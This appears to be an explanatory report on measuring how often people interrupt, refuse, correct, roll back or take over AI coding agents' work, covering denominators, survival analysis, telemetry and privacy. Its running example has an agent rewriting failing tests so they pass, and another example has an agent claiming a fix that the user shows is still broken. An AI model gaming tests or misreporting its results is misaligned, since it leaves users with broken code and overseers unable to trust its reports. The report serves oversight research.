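# How often people interrupt, correct and undo the work of AI agents, and what the rates mean

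## How people step in while an agent works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages. People who give an agent work sometimes step in, either during the work or afterwards. They may stop the agent, tell it that it went wrong, decline something it proposes to do, undo what it did, or do the job themselves. Any such act is an *intervention*, and an *intervention rate* is the number of interventions divided by a stated amount of agent activity.

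Most of the data on these rates come from coding agents, which write and repair software, so the example below is a coding session. A programmer can test an agent's change before releasing it and can usually restore a file. Sent emails and booked flights are harder to undo, so people may supervise agents differently when they do those tasks.

### One session, from request to reply

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended.) This example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result,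 which the model uses to produce its next step, and the loop repeats.

Here the model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three now pass. The model then writes a closing message with no tool request, and the loop ends.

Each of the five actions in that sequence is a *tool call*. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and the moment it stops, whether it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. A *session* is one continuous piece of work between user and agent, made up of one or more turns. These definitions are not standard across the industry. Anthropic's description of the loop counts every round trip between model and tools as a turn, so the example has four turns by that count and one by the definition above. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about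 a competing agent, uses the wider sense. The meaning of "session" also varies. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can reopen an old conversation under the same identifier, so one logged session may contain two pieces of work done far apart in time.

An agent may need approval before some tool calls. A *permission prompt* is a request for that approval, and what triggers one depends on a setting. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in Claude Code's Manual mode the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer would normally see a prompt before the first test run and another before the edit. She can approve, write a standing rule that lets the test command run without asking from then on, or decline, which is called a *refusal*. If the model proposes to make the tests pass by rewriting them, a programmer who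 reads the proposed edit will refuse it. The turn can continue after a refusal. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it cannot go on. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub, the user can attach an explanation to the refusal.

Many sessions contain hardly any permission prompts, because an *auto-approve* setting lets the agent act without them. Recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions with a setting of this kind, called auto mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as risky. A block by the classifier doesn't count as an intervention, because the user did nothing.

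An *interruption* is when the programmer stops the agent before its turn has ended. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for instructions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded sessions from open-source programmers, includes an example. A user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

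The programmer can also send a correction without stopping the agent. Claude Code passes the message to the model as soon as the running tool calls finish, within the same turn. Because the message halts nothing and arrives before the turn ends, it is neither an interruption nor the after-the-fact complaint described next, and a careful log labels it separately. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* documents a key that sends waiting messages at once. Pressing it either interrupts the turn or leaves it running, depending on what the agent is doing at that moment, so a record of the keystroke alone doesn't establish whether the turn was interrupted.

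After the agent's turn ends, the programmer reads its closing message and perhaps the code. She may then reply with *pushback*, which Baumann and colleagues sort into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing"). In one of their examples, the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

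She may also restore the files to what they were before the agent acted, which is a *rollback*. Claude Code saves earlier states, or *checkpoints*, to allow this. Or she may open auth.ts and repair the code herself. This is a *takeover*, in which the user finishes or repairs the work instead of directing the agent. A takeover in a code editor can leave no trace in the agent's log, but it is easier to see in a shared browser. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people and an agent working on the same web pages and tracked who took each action. People took over for things like captchas and awkward drop-down menus. Some then handed control back, while others finished the task alone.

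A single mistake by an agent can produce several of these events. For example, a programmer might press Escape, restore two files and complain about a third within a minute, which would count as an interruption, a rollback and pushback.

### What is easily mistaken for an intervention

Agents also stop on their own, for example to ask the programmer which of two login libraries to use. This is an *agent-initiated stop*. The user hasn't interrupted the agent, and the answer isn't a correction unless it is something like "neither, you have misread the file", which is pushback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such questions separately from interruptions, but other work combines the two. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that rewrites programs from one programming language into another.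 When the managing agent cannot resolve a problem, it passes the problem to another agent that stands in for the user and handles what it can. Each problem that still reaches the human counts as a user intervention. A low count under that rule means that the agents seldom needed to ask, but it doesn't measure how often a person watching them would have wanted to stop them.

Permission prompts are similar to interventions, but the user does not initiate the pause. The user's response counts as an intervention only if they decline the request.

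Users also send messages that give the agent its next planned step, such as "Good, now add a test for expired passwords." These carry the work forward without criticizing it. Baumann and colleagues don't count them as pushback, and neither does *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions. Timing alone does not identify a next step, because a user can write one while the agent is still busy. In Codex CLI, the Tab key holds a message for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Copilot CLI has no separate queue and treats anything the user types during the work as steering. The same message would look like a follow-up in a Codex CLI log and like a mid-turn correction in a Copilot CLI log.

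The hardest case is when the user changes their mind about the goal. The programmer asks for a password login, sees it working, and decides that visitors should not need accounts at all. The agent made no mistake, but the labelling rules of Baumann and colleagues count a mid-task change of requirements as a "correction". Kim and colleagues count a change of direction only when the user makes it because of what the agent did, which is closer to what most readers of a rate will assume. Their rule can be hard to apply, though, since seeing the finished login page may be what changed the programmer's mind. The workable way to measure this is to classify what the user does. If the programmer states the new goal after the agent's turn ends, it is a new request. If the programmer presses Escape to state it, it is an interruption, because the agent did stop, and whoever analyses the log should record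 the changed goal as the reason. If the reason isn't recorded, the same agent will look worse when it works for people who often change their minds.

### Approving beforehand, or watching

People mainly supervise agents either by approving each action before the agent takes it or by watching the agent work, ready to stop it. The two styles produce different events even when the same agent makes the same mistakes.

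Two programmers can both catch the agent from the earlier example before it gets away with rewriting the tests instead of fixing the code, yet leave different records. A programmer who approves each action declines the edit at the permission prompt, which counts as one refusal. A programmer who watches the agent work sees the edit, presses Escape and restores the file, which counts as one interruption and one rollback. On a chart of interruptions per turn, the first programmer's session would look trouble-free. If that programmer switched from approving to watching, the interruption rate would rise even though the quality of the agent's work hadn't changed. A new default setting can cause the same switch for thousands of users at once.

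Some users who stop approving each step do not watch closely either. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files freely and the user reviews all the changes afterwards. Mistakes then show up mostly as pushback and rollbacks, when the agent may already have built a lot on top of them.

Neither approving an agent's actions nor watching it work guarantees attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop reading closely what they approve. An approval in the log is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the edit. Anthropic defines agentic coding as work during which the user can "watch, redirect, or step away", and a session in which nobody pressed a key looks the same in the log whether the programmer followed every line or stepped away.

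### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Suppose a company reports that its intervention rate has halved, from eight interventions per hundred turns to four. The agents may be making fewer errors. Users may trust the agents more, and leave mistakes they notice because they expect the agent to fix them. Or users may be checking the agents' work less. For simplicity, the invented figures below assume that every error matters, that no turn contains more than one error, and that people intervene only over errors.

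| Per hundred turns | Errors | Errors noticed | Interventions | Errors not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Agents err less | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Users trust more | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Users look less | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The last three rows have the same intervention rate but differ in the final column, which counts *missed errors*, the errors that mattered and that the user did not notice in time to correct. Missed errors halve if the agents have improved and triple if the users have stopped looking. The greater trust in the third row may or may not be harmless, depending on whether the agent later repairs the four mistakes that users saw and let pass, which the table doesn't show. In practice the causes also overlap, since a person who trusts an agent has less reason to look.

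Product teams use such rates to decide how often their software should bother people. *Auto review*, from the code-editor company Cursor, tracks the share of chats in which a blocked action ends in a prompt to the user. It calls these prompts interruptions because the agent interrupts the person, the reverse of how this report uses the word. Laboratories treat interventions as evidence about their models. Anthropic has cited the number of interventions per session alongside the success rate to argue that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and Kim and colleagues use recorded pushback to test new agents. Employers can buy similar measurements. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, the engineering-analytics firm jellyfishresearch sorted long-running turns by how much supervision they received and compared how much code they produced. That comparison alone doesn't show whether light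 supervision reflects efficient delegation or neglect.

Regulators use these rates differently, because they must decide what human oversight of agents should consist of. Anthropic advises them not to require approval of every action and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The company sells these agents and gains from lighter rules, but approval fatigue is some reason to follow its advice. Doing so would make the regulator's job harder, because a count of approvals is easier to audit than people's ability to intervene. To show that people could have intervened, and would have noticed when they needed to, a company has to produce evidence about sessions in which they did nothing.

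## Defining the rate: what to count and what to divide by

Statisticians call the denominator of a rate the *exposure*:

*rate = events ÷ exposure*

The event is one kind of intervention, such as an interruption. The exposure is the amount of agent activity in which that event could have happened, so it depends on the event. A user can interrupt only a running turn, refuse only at a permission prompt, and roll back only a turn that changed something. Pushback can appear in any user message except the first one of a session, when there is no earlier work to complain about. The choice of exposure can change a rate noticeably. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers, with an average of 9.2 user requests per session, so opening requests made up about 11% of the total. At that share, a pushback rate of 40% of all requests would rise to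 45% if opening requests were left out.

It is safer to calculate separate rates for interruptions, refusals and pushback than to add them together. A combined total has no single measure of exposure to divide by, and one mistake can be counted three times. The rest of this section mostly uses interruptions.

### One set of logs, opposite trends

In the first quarter, users at a hypothetical company run 1,000 sessions with 8,000 turns, 120,000 tool calls and 400 agent-hours, and they interrupt 400 times. In the second quarter, they run the same number of sessions with 4,000 turns, 240,000 tool calls and 600 agent-hours, and they interrupt 320 times.

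| Interruptions divided by | Question it answers | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | How often does a request end with the user stopping the agent? | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Sessions | How many times does a user stop the agent in one piece of work? | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Tool calls | How many stops are there for a given number of actions? | 3.3 per 1,000 | 1.3 per 1,000 |
| Agent-hours | How often does a user stop an agent that is running? | 1.00 per hour | 0.53 per hour |

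The company could truthfully announce that interruptions rose by 60%, or that they fell by 20%, 47% or 60%, depending on which rate it used. The rates diverge because the average turn grew from 3 minutes to 9, and from 15 tool calls to 60. The rate per turn equals the rate per hour multiplied by the hours per turn, so it rose by 60% because turns became three times as long while the rate per hour fell by only 47%.

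A fifth measure is the share of sessions with at least one interruption. The totals above aren't enough to calculate it, because the first quarter's 400 interruptions could be spread over 400 sessions (40%) or concentrated in 40 sessions with ten each (4%). In the second case, most users have a smooth experience and a few have a terrible one.

Each exposure also needs a counting rule. When a user sends a message to a working agent without stopping it, the message usually joins the turn already under way, so a script that counts user messages overcounts turns and understates the rate. Sampling can skew rates per tool call. Anthropic randomly sampled individual tool calls from its public API because it could not link them into sessions, and it warns that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row.

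Agent-hours are the easiest denominator to get wrong. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of production traffic, including 35,037 coding-agent sessions, and found that sessions spend far more time idle than executing. Dividing by the time from the first message to the last would make almost any interruption rate look tiny. Baumann and colleagues use two better measures, the total duration of the turns and the length of the session minus idle gaps longer than two minutes. The first suits interruptions, since nobody can interrupt an idle agent, but it should also exclude time spent waiting at permission prompts. Hourly rates also depend on the speed of the model. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, and a user who stops the agent equally often per action will stop it more often per hour in that mode. When an agent runs several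 subagents at once, the analyst also has to decide whether five of them working for an hour count as one agent-hour or five.

### Longer turns and constant risk

Suppose that a user is equally likely to stop the agent in any minute, however long the turn has already run. The risk of an event per unit of time, among cases where it has not yet happened, is the *hazard*, written λ. If the hazard is constant, the probability that the user interrupts a turn that would otherwise last *t* minutes is

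*P = 1 − e^(−λt)*

At the first quarter's rate of one interruption per hour, λ is 1/60 per minute, so a 3-minute turn has a 4.9% chance of interruption and a 9-minute turn has a 13.9% chance. The chance is higher because the user has more time to stop the longer turn, even though the agent is no worse and the user is no stricter. The company's second-quarter figure was 8%, well below the 14% or so that longer turns alone would have produced. The rise per turn is therefore compatible with a fall in the risk per minute.

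Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same formula to agents failing at tasks, measuring time by how long a human would need for the work. His rule of thumb that doubling the duration squares the probability of success also applies to interruptions. At this hazard, about 95.1% of 3-minute turns and 90.5% of 6-minute turns finish without interruption.

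Most turns end because the agent finishes or asks a question. If that happens after four minutes, we know that the user didn't interrupt in those four minutes, but not whether they would have interrupted in the fifth. In survival analysis, this turn is *censored* at four minutes, so it adds four minutes to the exposure and no event. If the hazard is constant, the estimate of λ is the total number of interruptions divided by the total minutes that all turns ran, including turns that nobody interrupted.

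Leaving out the turns that ended naturally makes the estimated interruption rate far too high. If the first quarter's interruptions fell evenly within turns of about three minutes, the 400 interrupted turns lasted a minute and a half on average, or 10 hours in total. Dividing 400 by 10 gives 40 interruptions per hour, when the true rate is 1 per hour.

The reverse mistake is to count every turn equally, whatever its length. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives an example with six smokers and six non-smokers. Within a year, one person in each group dies and another drops out after 6 months, so the proportion who died is 17% in both. But the smoker died after 6 months and the non-smoker after 12, so the smokers contributed 5 years of observation and the non-smokers 5.5. The death rate per year is therefore higher among the smokers.

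When natural endings are treated as censored, the usual method assumes that the reason for censoring is unrelated to the risk of the event, as Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. Agents probably violate this assumption, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps running until someone stops it, while an agent that is doing well finishes early. The data therefore cannot show how many turns users would have stopped if every turn had run for an hour. They can still be used to estimate the *cause-specific hazard*, which is the rate of interruption among the turns still running at a given moment. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes how a case leaves this group as soon as it ends for any reason.

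### If the risk changes during a turn

A constant hazard is a convenient baseline, but real users may depart from it, for example by watching closely for the first minute and then looking away. When the hazard varies, interruptions per agent-hour are an average of the hazard, weighted by how much running time falls in each part of a turn. *Average Hazard as Harmonic Mean* gives the algebra for the case without censoring. Longer turns put more weight on the later minutes, so the hourly rate can fall because the mix of minutes changed. The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each band of running time, such as the first minute, minutes one to five and everything later. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* does this for leukaemia patients, splitting their follow-up at week 10.

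The interruption rate can fall across the bands even if no one loses interest as a turn goes on. Suppose half of all turns belong to watchful users, who interrupt at a constant two per hour, and half to users who never interrupt. The combined rate starts at one per hour. If turns end only when interrupted, 14% of the watchful users' turns are still running after an hour, and the combined rate has dropped to about 0.24 per hour because most of the remaining turns belong to users who never interrupt.

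Research on agent failures has run into the same difficulty. Ord explained failure data with a constant hazard, but later analyses fitted a falling hazard to the same data, and Ord came to agree with them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such pooled curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish these explanations, under some further assumptions. For interruptions, the nearest equivalent is to compare many turns by the same user.

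Analysts can measure progress through a turn in tool calls instead of time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for an event in a simulation, with one row of data per agent and step. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the event happens at each step, given that it has not happened yet. Using the same method with tool calls as the steps and a user interruption as the event gives a hazard per tool call, which doesn't change when the model gets faster.

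### Who used the agent, and for what

An overall rate can change even if no individual user's behavior does. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If each group supplies half the turns, the overall rate is 7%. If new users then join and double the total number of turns, experienced users supply a quarter of them and the rate drops to 6%. Such a shift is realistic, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

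The correction is to compare cohorts with equal experience, for instance people in their first 50 sessions this quarter with those in their first 50 sessions last quarter. Following the same individuals over time instead measures how people change with practice. It also has its own bias, because active users are more likely than others to appear in both periods, as Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) point out in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*.

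Cohorts also differ in the length of their turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the more a person knows about the subject of the work, the more Claude does per instruction. If people who have used the product for months also tend to know their subject better, longer turns may explain part of the gap between 5% and 9%. A comparison of cohorts should therefore also give the hourly rate.

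A shift toward harder tasks can produce the company's entire increase per turn. Suppose that in both quarters users interrupt 4% of turns on easy tasks and 12% on hard ones. If one turn in eight was on a hard task in the first quarter and one in two in the second, the overall rates are 5% and 8%. Applying the first quarter's mix of easy and hard turns to both quarters gives 5% each time. This method, *standardization*, requires sorting the tasks by the same rule throughout, and errors in automatic labels carry over into the result. The kind of task also matters. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, requests to write code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test code, and users interrupted the code-writing turns more.

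A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems, because chance gives both groups a similar mix of users and tasks. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that helps a coding agent recover from its own misbehaviour, and engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%. The result still depends on the choice of exposure. The agent's running time per session fell by 4.3%, though that change could be due to chance, so interventions per agent-hour hardly changed. Fewer interventions per session is a gain for engineers, but it is weak evidence that the agent caused less trouble per hour of work.

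### A few heavy users

A few users contribute far more data than most, so one person who interrupts often over thousands of turns can shift a company's rate. In the TraceLab data, the median session had one request and the 99th-percentile session had 137. About 16% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected come from a single code repository.

The pooled rate divides all interruptions by all turns, so heavy users count for more. Calculating a rate for each user and averaging those rates counts everyone equally. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) show this in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, using an example with two users in each group of an experiment. The control users have rates of 200/300 and 10/30, and the treatment users have rates of 20/24 and 100/200. The pooled rate is 64% in the control group and 54% in the treatment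 group, while the average of the users' rates is 50% in the control group and 67% in the treatment group. They recommend examining each segment of users separately when this happens.

Turns by the same user also resemble each other, so 8,000 turns contain less information than 8,000 independent observations. If every user supplies *m* turns and the correlation between two turns by the same user is *ρ*, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If 100 users supplied 80 turns each in the first quarter, with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 4.95, so the standard error of the 5% rate rises from 0.24 to 0.54 percentage points.

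Real users take unequal numbers of turns, so calculating the standard error requires a more general method. The method first finds the difference between each user's actual number of interruptions and the number that the overall rate predicts from that user's turns. The standard error is approximately the standard deviation of these differences, divided by both the average number of turns per user and the square root of the number of users. Deng and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of different sizes. The true standard error was 0.0090. The method gave 0.0091, while treating the observations as independent gave 0.0052.

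### What auto-approve does to the count

With auto-approve on, users can't refuse an action at a prompt but can still interrupt it, so some would-be refusals become interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, so 1,000 prompts yield about 30 refusals. Suppose the agent took the same 1,000 actions with auto-approve on and no classifier blocked any of them. If users noticed 10 of the 30 unwanted actions and pressed Escape, refusals would fall from 30 to 0 and interruptions would rise from 0 to 10.

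The agent proposed as many unwanted actions as before, but neither count shows this. Adding the two counts doesn't help much, since the total falls from 30 to 10 only because people let 20 unwanted actions through without objecting.

The setting also changes the exposure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that under the older default of manual approval, a user could not start a large task and walk away. Once users can walk away, turns get longer, which raises the rate per turn, and fewer people are watching, which lowers the rate per hour. The change of default in August 2026 therefore breaks any series of Claude Code refusals or interruptions that spans it.

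A report should give both refusals per prompt and interruptions per agent-hour for each permission setting. Even then, people who choose auto-approve may differ from other users in experience and in the tasks they bring. Users may also do some of their supervision earlier, by writing rules about what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) accounts for this by recording the number of prompts separately from the total time users spend intervening, and by including the time they spend setting up rules.

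### The minimum to report

A reported rate should state which event it counts and how the log identifies that event, along with the raw number of events. It should give the exposure and its counting rule, and enough other totals for a reader to recalculate the rate per turn, session, tool call and hour. Readers also need the dates, the product version, the permission settings, the number of users and an uncertainty interval clustered by user. A claim about a trend needs the mix of experience and tasks in both periods. For the invented company's second quarter, assuming the same 100 users and correlation as before, the core of such a report might read:

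Users pressed Escape during 320 of 4,000 turns (8.0%; 95% interval 6.6% to 9.4%, clustered by user). The 100 users ran 1,000 sessions, with 240,000 tool calls and 600 agent-hours, excluding time waiting for a user. Half of the turns were on hard tasks, up from one in eight in the first quarter.

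## Recording interventions, including those made outside the agent

The invented company's count of 320 interruptions is only as accurate as the log it comes from. People also intervene in places an agent's log doesn't cover, such as a code editor or version control, the software that stores successive versions of a project. The log must also include every turn, even the many in which the user did nothing, so that the company can calculate the exposure, meaning the number of turns in which someone could have intervened.

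### What a record needs

Suppose the programmer with the failing tests is working in auto mode and sees the agent rewrite the tests instead of the code. She presses Escape and restores the test file. A useful record of the interruption might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 |
| Place | User 17, session 841, turn 3, 97 seconds into the turn |
| Software | Agent, model and version numbers |
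| Kind of intervention | Interruption (Escape key) |
| Agent's last action | Edited auth.test.ts |
| Permission mode | Auto |
| User present | Yes, typed 20 seconds earlier |
| Already changed | Two files edited, nothing committed or sent |
| What happened next | User restored auth.test.ts after 15 seconds and sent a new instruction after 40 |

The rollback gets its own record with the same turn number, so that an analyst can see that both events concern one mistake.

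Recording the agent's last action helps explain why a user stopped it. Claude Code has a planning mode, which the agent leaves by calling a tool once its plan is ready. That tool makes up 0.1% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues collected, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Many users evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. Without a record of the last action, those stops would look the same as stops made halfway through a bad edit.

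The user's presence matters most for turns that nobody interrupted. Claude Code can run a script when a permission prompt has waited about six seconds without a keystroke, or when the user hasn't typed for about a minute after the agent finished. Both are rough signs of absence, since a person reading a long edit types nothing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so even someone at the keyboard may be following very little.

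The last field has to stay open for a while, and the conversation often lacks the information needed to fill it in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what a coding agent had done. Only 9.33% had a visible resolution. In the rest, the problem may have been fixed by the agent, fixed by hand by the developer, or never fixed.

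### What Claude Code records

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the events. Each event includes an identifier for the user prompt that triggered it, so an analyst can group the events from one turn. When the permission mode changes, an event records the old and new modes. Optional traces record how long each tool call waited for a permission decision, and an analyst can subtract those waits from agent-hours.

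Refusals are the best-documented intervention. Every permission decision produces an event called `tool_decision`, which labels the source of the decision. The label `user_reject` means the user chose "No", and `user_abort` means the user dismissed the prompt without answering. A dismissal is best counted as an interruption if the turn stopped there and as a refusal if the turn continued. Other labels cover approvals by the user and automatic decisions by settings or scripts.

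The denominator of a refusal rate should exclude those automatic decisions. If settings made 900 of 1,000 decisions, and the user approved 97 and refused 3, the user refused 3% of prompts, but dividing by all 1,000 decisions would give 0.3%. Filtering by label works in ordinary terminal sessions but fails when another program runs Claude Code, because a call that matches one of the user's saved rules then gets the same label as a new answer from the user.

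None of the listed events records a user pressing Escape mid-turn or restoring a checkpoint. To find interruptions, an analyst has to read the session transcript, a file on the user's computer in which Claude Code writes "Request interrupted by user". Another version of this marker ends with "for tool use", so a search for the exact first phrase misses some stops. The transcript format can also change with any release.

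Another option is to write hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic noted that the hook for a finished response doesn't run if the user interrupted, so a script that counts turns this way leaves out every interrupted turn. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, cancelling a running tool doesn't trigger the hook for failed tool calls either. The hook for a submitted prompt overcounts user requests, because it also runs for scheduled tasks and for subagents reporting back. It works better to combine the hooks and look for turns that have a start but neither a normal finish nor a technical error. These are likely interruptions, which can be confirmed in the transcript.

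Measuring pushback requires the text of the user's messages, but by default the telemetry records only their length. It also omits the details of tool calls, so an analyst can see that a user refused an edit but not which file the edit would have changed.

Software updates can also change the counts. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code labelled some interruptions and some failed permission requests as `user_reject`, so refusals could appear to drop after an upgrade. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic changed the hook that runs after a successful tool call so that it also runs when a new message has interrupted the turn. A log built on that hook contains more tool calls after the change, even if the agents behave as before.

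Anthropic documents the same decision event, with the same source labels, for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office tasks. Both Claude Code and Cline, another coding agent, export events only after someone turns OpenTelemetry on, so a company that starts measuring after it changes a default setting will have little earlier data for comparison.

### Interventions that the log misses

Tang and colleagues left silent rejections and direct edits to the code out of their study because these cannot appear in a chat log, though they sometimes appear in other records.

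**Hand edits and restored files.** A script can save a fingerprint of each file (a short code computed from its contents) when a turn starts, when it ends and when the user sends the next message. If the file changed after the turn ended, somebody or something other than the agent edited it. If its fingerprint again matches the one from the start of the turn, somebody rolled the file back, whether through the agent, the editor or version control. Claude Code also has a hook that runs when a named file changes, whatever program wrote to it. Automatic formatters trigger both methods, so the analyst has to exclude their changes. An edit to lines the agent wrote may be a takeover, while an edit elsewhere may be the programmer's own work.

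**Reverts in version control.** The command `git revert` undoes an earlier commit, or saved set of changes, by adding a new commit whose default message includes the earlier commit's identifier. Claude Code can log the identifiers of the commits it makes, so a script can match reverts to the agent's commits. If a team combines several commits into one before merging them, the identifiers change and the match fails. If someone discards changes before committing them, the project's history has no record of it, and only the fingerprints will show it.

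A user who closes the terminal window while the agent is working has interrupted it, but a crash can look the same in the logs. The analyst can report a range for the interruption rate to account for this. In the invented company's data, 320 of the 4,000 turns were known interruptions. If another 60 had a start but no recorded end, the interruption rate would be between 8.0% (if all 60 were crashes) and 9.5% (if all 60 were closed windows).

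A user who sends nothing after an agent's turn may be satisfied or may have abandoned the session. Checking whether the agent's changes were committed, and whether the user soon made the same request in a new session, helps distinguish the two. A short survey at the end of a random sample of sessions can be used to estimate how many of the cases that remain unclear were failures.

To find corrections made days later, a script can search subsequent commits for changes to lines that the agent wrote, though many such changes are ordinary development. Every session needs the same follow-up period, such as 60 days, or recent work will seem to need fewer corrections only because people have had less time to find the problems. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the analyst must keep copies to link a correction made in week six to the session that produced the code.

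Outside coding, evidence of interventions is more scattered. An employee may correct an agent's email by sending another, or cancel a booking by phone, and neither action will appear in the agent's log.

### Replaying the agent's edits

Baumann and colleagues measured what users did with agents' code by reconstructing it line by line. Their method needs the file from the previous commit, the log of the agent's edits and the file the user committed.

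1. Start with the file from the previous commit and tag every line as "base".
2. Apply the agent's first edit, compare the file before and after, and tag each new line as "agent".
3. Repeat this for every later edit in order, updating the tags and keeping a running total of the lines that the agent has produced.
4. Compare the result with the committed file and count how many "agent" lines are still there.

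Suppose the agent adds 10 lines to auth.ts and then rewrites 4 of them. It has produced 14 lines in all, and 10 are in the file when it finishes. The programmer deletes 3 of those and commits the other 7. Baumann and colleagues calculate two rates from such counts:

*coding efficiency = surviving agent lines ÷ all lines the agent produced = 7 ÷ 14 = 50%*

*code survival = surviving agent lines ÷ agent lines present when it finished = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%*

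Coding efficiency goes down when the agent rewrites its own code, which, according to Baumann and colleagues, typically happens after the user pushes back. Code survival leaves out those rewrites and measures only what the user did to the finished work, so it is the better guide to unlogged interventions. The three lines that the programmer deleted by hand lower code survival even if she never complained to the agent.

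But a deleted line may not have been wrong. The programmer may have dropped a working feature, removed temporary debugging code or moved the lines to another file. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, in 4 it reappeared with few changes, and in 4 the committed code somewhat resembled it. Moved or rewritten code therefore accounts for about 8% of deletions, with a range of 4% to 15% because the sample is small. The check doesn't show why users deleted the other 92. Surviving code isn't necessarily correct either, since a user may commit it without reading it.

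The replay can go wrong if the user and the agent edit a file at the same time, because the log may then not match the file's real state. Shell commands that rewrite files are also harder to replay than direct edits, since a log may contain only the command, not the text it produced. Sessions can be hard to link to commits too, because one session may lead to several commits and several sessions may contribute to one. Baumann and colleagues could match lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions, and they calculated the two rates from those.

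### Sessions that never reach the data

Sessions enter the SWE-chat collection only if the user commits something. If a user abandons everything the agent did, the session log isn't committed and the researchers never see it. The collection therefore probably overstates how well agents do.

Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. A language model rated the success of each collected session from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions were abandoned and each deserved a zero, the true mean would be

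*73.2 × (1 − a)*

Scoring abandoned sessions as zero gives a mean of 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned, 58.6 if 20% were and 51.2 if 30% were. Zero is a harsh score, since a user can learn something useful from a session and still throw away the code. If abandoned sessions scored 30 on average, the mean with 20% abandoned would be 64.6. The share of sessions abandoned is a larger uncertainty, and it cannot be determined from the collection.

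The same reasoning applies to intervention rates, although the direction of the bias is less certain. A user may interrupt an agent five times before giving up, or may leave after one bad answer without interrupting at all. Suppose users interrupted 5% of the recorded turns and a fifth of all turns are missing. If users interrupted none of the missing turns, the true rate is 4%, and if they interrupted 20% of them, it is 8%. The higher figure may be nearer the truth, because sessions that end with an interruption before the agent has produced anything meaningful seldom lead to a commit. Baumann and colleagues found that this was one of the most common failures in the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings.

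A company can get more complete data on its own sessions by logging each one when it starts, and Claude Code's telemetry has a counter for this. The difference between the number of sessions started and the number that led to a commit is an upper limit on abandoned coding sessions, because some users only wanted to ask a question. The company should recalculate this difference every quarter, since a change in the share of missing sessions can create a trend in the recorded ones.

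### The privacy cost

These records also show how closely each employee supervises the agent. Anthropic describes the events as a source for security audits, and when a user signs in with a Claude account, they normally include the user's email address. An employer could rank named workers by how often they refuse an action, how quickly they answer prompts and how long they are active at the keyboard. The exported data goes only to the system the employer chooses, not to Anthropic, but that doesn't protect workers from the employer.

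Ranking people would also make the measurements less reliable, because workers who want to look careful could wait ten seconds before approving an action or refuse harmless ones.

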